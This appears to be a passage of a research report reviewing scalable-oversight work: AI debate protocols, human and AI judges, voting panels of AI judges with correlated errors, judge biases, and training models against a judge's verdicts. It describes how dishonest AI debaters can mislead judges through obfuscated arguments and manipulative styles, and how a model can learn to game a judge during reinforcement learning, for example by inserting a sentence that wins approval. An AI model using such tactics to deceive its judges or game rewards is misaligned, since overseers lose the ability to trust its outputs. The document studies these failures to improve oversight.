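Lying turned out to be easier than this in debates between people. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics questions that have simple but surprising answers. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. Their rules for AI debaters let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning.

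They found no way to stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion with a mistake that neither debater can find. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, isn't prime, but nobody has publicly found its factors. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X, and none between X and RSA-2048 itself, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number.

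A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano thought they could build less obvious arguments of the same kind for every physics question they had studied. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge sees ten sound steps, a debater who says the rest are sound too, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake but can't point to it. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the opponent were dishonest.

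Expertise doesn't necessarily help the honest side. An expert may be rightly confident from long experience with similar problems that an answer is wrong, but still be unable to find the faulty step in an argument written in terms a layperson can follow.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing who has to find the mistake. A prover splits the main claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick one estimate, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that in the next round. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both claims 50%. The prover doesn't know the factors either, so it can't show which estimate is wrong, and the trick fails.

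An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can beat any estimator, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If an argument has 100 independent steps that all have to be right, and the estimator gives each step 99% instead of 100%, the chance that they all hold falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, although no single estimate is far off. The same change would hardly affect an argument that a program works because it passed 100 tests, if passing any 90 would have been enough.

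This protocol therefore rejects some sound arguments, especially long chains in which every link matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, and think people should be suspicious anyway of arguments that depend on the exact combination of many rough judgements. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed an error in how the main theorem defined stability in an early version of the paper. The corrected theorem still assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly, so it offers no protection if a persuasive debater misleads the judge.

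### The first experiments

Researchers tested AI critics and AI debaters separately at first. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when an AI critic suggested some. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT mostly on code in which people had planted bugs. It caught far more planted bugs than paid reviewers with a median of five years' experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each example, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

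In early experiments, debate helped judges most when they couldn't see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debaters argued about a long story that only they had read. Debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, included mathematics and programming questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those questions, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

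### Human judges with opinions of their own

Most people who judge a disputed question already have a view about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as claims about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. In each session, a judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters (debate) or one AI adviser (consultancy), and answered again. The judges could ask questions, and the AI models, all copies of GPT-4o, could cite reference sources. In consultancy, the researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was right about half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after, over 448 sessions of each kind.

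| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate ended 10 points ahead overall. It led by 15 points among judges with mainstream views and by 5 among sceptics, though the 5-point lead could be due to chance.

Judges' overall accuracy changed little under consultancy because advisers swayed them strongly towards both right and wrong answers. The published figures imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser defended the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended the wrong one. Debate's lead therefore depends on how often advisers are wrong. If the adviser had been right three-quarters of the time and judges had responded in the same way, consultancy would have reached about 72%, slightly better than debate.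 So Rahman and colleagues show that debate protects judges from an adviser who is as likely to mislead them as to help, but not that it beats an adviser who is usually honest.

Debate also gave judges a better idea of how much they knew. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard a single adviser. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

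*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The study divided 507 participants among five conditions. In each condition, about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant judged one question with two possible answers. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers told each one which answer to defend.

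Among people who judged the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise is statistically significant but probably overstates debate's effect. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group began at about 50%. If bad luck explains part of that low start, the debate group would have improved somewhat just by answering again. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance with so few people. Two other groups read a debate before a discussion, and they improved by 11 and 4 points after reading the debate. The average gain across all three debate groups is about 10 points, which is more believable and not far from the 7 points in Rahman and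 colleagues' study.

Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which is not clearly better than guessing. After a debate, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only about a quarter of all judges were that confident.

Carro and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if small groups of these judges had voted. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure for people in the study. This analysis reused judgements they had already collected, so it doesn't independently confirm that debate works, but it suggests that voting is an easy way to get more accurate answers from several judges. Discussing the debate in small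 groups for up to ten minutes didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Weaker AI models as judges

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like a weaker AI model to judge debates between stronger ones. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others didn't change significantly.

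The title of the paper makes this sound worse for the AI judges than it was. Most of them already knew the answers, so they had little to gain from debate. After a debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still right far more often than people were. To give the judges more to learn, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Debate then helped GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) but made no clear difference to the three other large models. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that didn't change its mind may have failed to recognize those reasons, or may just have been playing its assigned role.

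Voting after a debate did not make any panel of AI judges significantly more accurate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. This is partly because the experiment instructed a narrow majority of judges to hold the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. If every judge followed its instructions, the vote would be right 50% of the time.

The results for discussions between AI judges are more worrying. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. Requiring everyone to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which might explain the difference, but the models in the mixed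 panels were also told to play people of different ages and backgrounds.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when an AI judge benefits from debate. In its experiments, from May, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

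The researchers averaged two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that accepted everything would score badly. They also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked something out for themselves instead of summarising what they had read.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
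|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic has something to add and the judge verifies it.

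This is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment doesn't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable overall. The size of the gain also depends on how the prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

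When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94 to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser to defend the proposed answer didn't bring consultancy's results any closer to debate's, so the benefit came from the criticism and not just from more AI output.

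### An objection the judge can check

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case in which a critic changed the verdict. The problem involves trees, diagrams in which every point except the top one hangs from another point. Each point's count is one plus the number of points anywhere below it. Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, the program has to build a tree with *n* points whose counts add up to *s*, if one exists.

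The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample cases and one trivial case, found nothing wrong, and accepted the program. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so the program would fail on a request such as *n* = 3 and *s* = 3.

The judge could check this without trusting the critic. Three points can form only two shapes. If two points hang directly from the top one, the counts are 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. If the points form a chain, the counts are 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6. A total of 3 is therefore impossible, but the program accepts it because its test rejects only totals smaller than 3. The judge rejected the program without having to know how to write a correct one. It could have used the same sums to catch the critic inventing a false minimum, so in this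 kind of case lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But a checkable objection only helps if the judge checks it. In another case, the proposer's code worked for every number from 1 upwards but failed at 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the code treated 0 as a special case, though the code did no such thing. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

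### Style and speaking order

Even a careful judge may respond to how a debater argues instead of what the debater has shown. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues measured this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026). AI models debated which of two suspects was guilty, one defending the true solution and the other accusing an innocent person. The debaters weren't allowed to make up facts. The 369 human judges hadn't read the stories, and each saw one debate. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style, which could be dwelling on early impressions, adding length, reasoning fallaciously or using jargon. They assigned these styles equally often to the right and wrong sides.

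Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which would raise a side's chance of winning an otherwise even debate from 50% to about 59%. Estimates for the four styles of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to show that any one style worked.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the manipulation had persuaded at least one of six AI judges and hadn't backfired with any of them. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks already known to work on at least one judge, and ordinary bad arguments would probably have less effect. However, training an AI model to win debates would also favor tactics that work, so this selection may be fairly realistic.

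Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a much bigger difference than the manipulation made. But there were only four stories, and each had the same speaking order in all its debates, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Warning judges about manipulative tactics might therefore help, although people who notice manipulation may already be better judges. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive.

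Liu and colleagues show that rhetoric can still sway judges in a debate, but they didn't test whether debate makes judges more or less vulnerable to it than a single adviser does. A single adviser can use the same tricks with nobody to object, and a single adviser very easily misled the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study.

### Why the results differ

The four recent studies reach different conclusions partly because they set up debate differently.

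| | Judges | What the judge could check | Who chose the sides | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people with views on COVID-19 | Evidence the debaters cited | Researchers | Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Five AI models | The whole problem and solution | Debaters | Gains in three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people and eight AI models | The debaters' arguments | Researchers | One group of people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%; AI results mixed |
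| Liu and colleagues | 369 people | The facts the debaters chose to mention | Researchers | Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 points |

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. That explains the gains in the early experiments with hidden stories, and Carro and colleagues suggest it is one reason people learned more from their debates than AI judges did. A judge can lack information even when nothing is hidden from it, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. The judge in the tree problem could have worked out the minimum total on its own, but it didn't try until the critic mentioned it.

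Debaters choose what to mention, so a judge who relies on them for information can miss what both sides leave out. Liu and colleagues' judges couldn't check the story for such omissions, and they were right only about half the time overall. A judge with the full text might have been harder to manipulate, but would also have had less need for a debate.

The effect of debate on accuracy depends on how many judges start out right, as well as on the quality of the arguments, because only judges who start out wrong can improve and the rest can only get worse. This makes a rise from 41% hard to compare with a fall from 85%, even within the same study.

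The rule for choosing sides affects both how debate compares with consultancy and what the judge can learn from an objection. When there are two answers, an adviser who has to defend an assigned one will be wrong half the time, which puts consultancy at a disadvantage. Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer by letting the proposer defend its own solution, and debate still beat consultancy in three pairs. Their critic could also agree with the proposer, so the judge learned something from the fact that it objected. When researchers assign the sides, somebody always objects, and the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. Carver made the same complaint about a devil's advocate who had to dispute every intelligence estimate.

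All the accuracy figures in these studies come from questions with known answers. Tests showed whether the code worked, the detective stories came with solutions, and experts had checked the COVID-19 claims against scientific papers. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, which no specialist verified. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can also break an open-ended question, such as whether a research plan is any good, into small claims that a judge can check, but they haven't tested this. One possible difficulty is that in their pilot debates on mathematics problems, the models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. A judge could therefore wrongly reject an answer because a critic had correctly identified a faulty step.

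## Panels of AI judges

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even after hearing good arguments from both sides. An old remedy is to ask several judges and take a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this helps. Suppose five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and one judge's mistakes say nothing about another's. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, which happens with probability

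(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

(There are 10 ways to pick which three judges are right and 5 ways to pick which four.) So the panel is right about 84% of the time. Nine such judges would reach 90%, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a panel of five is right only 32% of the time.

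AI judges make panels cheap. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an influential 2024 experiment by Pat Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of small models from different families matched human judgements better than one large model, at a seventh of the cost. A family is a set of related models, usually from one company. But Condorcet's calculation assumes that judges make their mistakes independently of one another, which is not true of AI judges.

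### The effective number of votes

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Most panels fall between this and full independence, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of where a given panel lies.

Count a judge's error on a question as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if the judge is right, and let *v* be the variance of these errors. The average error of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. If there are *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* instead. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

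*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five judges with the same correlation would already be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.56 votes.

These figures come from Kohli's study *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For example, "Two dogs are running across a field" implies that some animals are outdoors, contradicts the claim that the dogs are asleep, and leaves open whether they are chasing a rabbit. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

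The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The published figures imply that all nine chose the same wrong label on 29 of these pairs.

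An answer counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what most people said, and people often disagreed about these pairs too. On average, 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel on the 51 pairs. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On this and two similar datasets, the nine AI judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes, while panels of ten people simulated from the human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

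Combining the votes differently, by giving more weight to the more accurate judges or by estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel of 32 judges on the same kinds of task and still found only about two effective votes.

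### Panels compared with their best member

The effective number of votes doesn't directly measure how often a majority will be right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), an audit from July, used correlation to predict this for panels of one model voting several times. A model that is right 70% of the time might have a 70% chance on every question, so extra votes would help, as Condorcet expected. Or it might always be right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so extra votes would change nothing. The correlation between its repeated votes shows which description is closer.

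Predictions that assumed the votes were independent were typically off by about 8 percentage points on one dataset and 9 on the other. Predictions that used the correlation between votes were off by less than one point. Yang and colleagues measured that correlation from the same votes whose accuracy they were predicting, so the result shows that the formula fits those votes but doesn't show that it can forecast accuracy. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation was at least 0.94 on the harder dataset. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

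Combining different models can also achieve very little. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) tested small AI models as judges of whether other models' answers were correct. The best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The panel gave about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824 but took three times as much judging. The difference is within sampling error, and this panel was the best of ten tried. The judges also had the reference answer, so their task was easier than most of the reviewing covered in this report.

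A panel can do worse than its best member if the other members are weak. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as the models collectively knowing the answers. But each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time.

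The table compares the three panels with their members. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best panel of three | 89.27% | 89.55% | 89.61% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

All three panels beat their average member, and the Colombian panel beat 11 of its 15 members. Without an answer key, nobody can be sure which judge is best, so a panel is a decent way to avoid relying on a bad one, even if it rarely does better than a good judge.

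### When different models do help

The best evidence for mixed panels comes from problems that the models solve themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model answer each problem twelve times and compared ways of choosing among the answers. On 674 olympiad problems, the model's most frequent answer was right 65.4% of the time, and the answer it scored highest was right 62.2% of the time. The most common answer from a panel of four models from different companies, each solving the problem separately, was right 72.6% of the time.

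Mixing models from different companies reduced the correlation between errors. It was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. But 0.47 is higher than the correlation in Kohli's panel, which gained almost nothing from voting, so low correlation can't be the whole explanation.

A mixed panel helps most when its members work out the answer separately and their wrong answers differ. Suppose two of four models correctly answer 204, and the others answer 96 and 310. The right answer wins the vote although half the panel is wrong. If the models were instead judging whether a given solution is correct, only one wrong verdict would be possible, so the two mistaken models would agree and the vote would be tied.

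A panel is less useful when its members tend to give the same wrong answer. If all four models in a panel fail on the same 10% of problems, and each independently has a 50% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer, all four will give it on 0.5⁴ × 10%, or about 0.6%, of problems. If the chance is 90%, they will all give it on about 6.6%. In Liu's experiments, the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems in a standard mathematics set, 3.0% of graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% of questions in a broad knowledge test with up to ten options. Liu also found that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

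A reviewer who accepts or rejects an essay is in the worse position, because there is only one way to be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this case with pairs of models assessing true and false claims. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, then the share that both accept is

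*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%, so a modest gain in accuracy can help more than a fairly large gain in diversity.

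The measurements agree with this. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of extracting the models' verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both methods read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers.)

Diversity may still help if someone chooses the judges carefully. Li and colleagues replaced one or two strong but similar judges with weaker, more unusual ones, and the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. They needed the answer key to find these swaps, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find them for work that has no answer key.

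Several models' findings can also be combined without a vote. The AI translation rater that merged three models' error reports could use a fault that only one of them had found, which a vote would have discarded.

### Why AI judges make the same mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company (about 0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can learn the same misconceptions, but outsiders can't inspect most of that text and so can't tell how much of the correlation it explains.

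Some questions are also harder for everyone. To account for this, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall with three levels and 14% with ten. The true share is probably larger, because questions that are easy for people can be hard for AI models.

On hard questions, most of the models often choose the same wrong answer, which does more damage than random guessing would. When models got a Colombian law question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 models missed five of the questions. The right answer to two of those was "both" or "none", but the models preferred a specific option that sounded plausible. Liu found that some shared errors in science came from a habit that every model had, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook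 unit when the question called for another.

### Biases toward position, length and their own answers

AI judges also have biases that don't depend on the subject. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists the best-known ones. Judges may prefer an answer because of where it appears (position bias), because it is longer (verbosity bias), or because they wrote it (self-preference).

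In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older families of open models compared pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Random guessing would reverse only half, so position was affecting the verdicts systematically. Newer and stronger judges do better. In Yang and colleagues' audit, the swap changed 32.0% of the smallest model's verdicts and 11.7 to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding meaningless padding to an answer misled the smallest model in 54.7% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%.

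Awuni and colleagues also found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after allowing for the quality of the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias in medicine, where every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests the judges were responding to something in the answers and not to the names. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias persists when judges have to follow written criteria, and on two benchmarks it was larger for longer answers.

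Self-preference isn't universal among AI judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for real differences in quality and found no clear self-preference in any of the three model families it checked.

Voting can dilute a judge's preference for its own answers because the other judges don't share its reason for favoring them. If all the judges prefer long answers, voting can't remove that preference. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because developers can run each comparison in both orders, as King and Worthington did.

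### False consensus and trusted references

A panel is most misleading when all its members accept something false. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, August 2026) measured how often this happens. The study took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different companies then judged each statement without looking anything up.

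To exclude very hard cases, Zhou and Lin counted only false statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had caught. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number and 3.1% of those with a changed name, about 3 and 18 times the rates expected if their errors were independent. When given a trusted reference for each statement, the same judges never unanimously accepted a false one.

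This was close to an ideal case, because each reference directly contradicted the false statement and the judge only had to compare the two. The researchers therefore also tested the judges on 190 false scientific claims, with abstracts of real papers as the references. Adding the abstracts reduced the number of claims that all three judges accepted from 10 to 0. A panel of larger models without references still unanimously accepted 21 of the 190.

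References can be hard to find, and a simple search tool often returned the wrong passages. With that tool, the judges accepted, by majority vote, 1.6% of false scientific claims, down from 21.1%, but they also accepted fewer true ones, 29.5%, down from 59.5%.

References also don't help with every kind of fault. In one set of 300 false statements, all of them self-contradictory, the panel's majority accepted 4 without references and 42 with them. Zhou and Lin think this is because a reference exposes conflicts with the evidence but not necessarily faults in a claim's own logic. That is discouraging for judging philosophical arguments, whose faults are often in their logic.

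### What unanimity is worth

Unanimous verdicts are usually more reliable than split ones. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. In Liu's experiments, a unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on the standard mathematics set but only 76.9% on graduate-level science and 70.2% on the broad knowledge test.

A panel's unanimous acceptance of a claim is weaker evidence that the claim is true if the panel often accepts false claims unanimously too. Across all the altered statements in Zhou and Lin's study, the three judges unanimously accepted 39.4% of true statements and 3.5% of false ones in the set with changed names. If half the statements are true, a unanimously accepted statement has a 92% chance of being true. In the set with changed numbers, the same judges, using the same voting rule, unanimously accepted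 27.3% of true statements and 20.1% of false ones, which gives a 58% chance under the same assumption.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a general reason for this, based on one model answering the same question many times. If the model's wrong answers are spread evenly over three alternatives, none of them can make up more than a third of its answers in the long run, so any answer that does must be right. But when only one wrong answer is possible, the model could give it every time, so no level of agreement proves that an answer is right. A panel that votes to accept or reject a policy memo also has only one possible wrong answer.

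Requiring unanimity can make a panel safer. When every judge must approve, adding a judge can't make the panel accept more faulty work, though it may make the panel reject more sound work. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested this rule on database queries whose correctness could be checked by running them. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

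Developers often save money by sending only split verdicts to a person, but this misses false consensus, where all the judges agree on a wrong verdict. They could estimate how often this happens by planting errors, as Zhou and Lin did. The estimate depends on the kind of error planted, though. The panel in that study seemed reliable on statements that contradicted themselves, yet its majority accepted 42.9% of the false statements with changed numbers. Having people recheck a random sample of unanimous verdicts would also cover errors that nobody thought to plant, provided those people don't share the panel's mistakes.

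## Training a model on a judge's verdicts

A judge can be accurate enough to grade ordinary work and still fail once developers train a model to win its approval. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, but accepts 95% of all answers, right or wrong, that contain the sentence "An independent reviewer has confirmed this result." Before training, the model writes that sentence in perhaps one answer in a thousand, so it hardly affects the judge's measured error rate. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the sentence becomes more common. Once it appears in every answer, the judge accepts 95% of wrong answers, up from about 10% before training.

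This is called reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward. The score comes from a test in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as comparing the model's final number with an answer key, and from an AI judge in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A confident tone won't change the result of comparing two numbers, though models can also learn shortcuts that pass tests.

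Reward hacking often follows a pattern that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2023, using a second model's scores as a stand-in for the real quality of the work. The reward and the real quality rise together at first, then quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

### Written criteria as rewards

Developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric for a memo on charging drivers to enter a city gives 4 points for estimating the effect on traffic, 3 for saying who would pay most, 1 for citing a comparable city and 2 for inventing no sources. A memo that does everything except say who would pay most gets 7 out of 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

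According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 report using criteria of this kind in training or data preparation. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over a long conversation. Researchers also use rubrics to train models for open-ended writing (*Writer-R1*, 2026) and research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026).

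Good criteria usually need to be specific to the task. *ActReview* (2026) trains a model to advise authors on their papers, and has GPT-5.4 write a separate rubric for each paper before training starts. A general rubric might reward any request for "additional experiments", even if the paper already included them. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches each question before writing its rubric.

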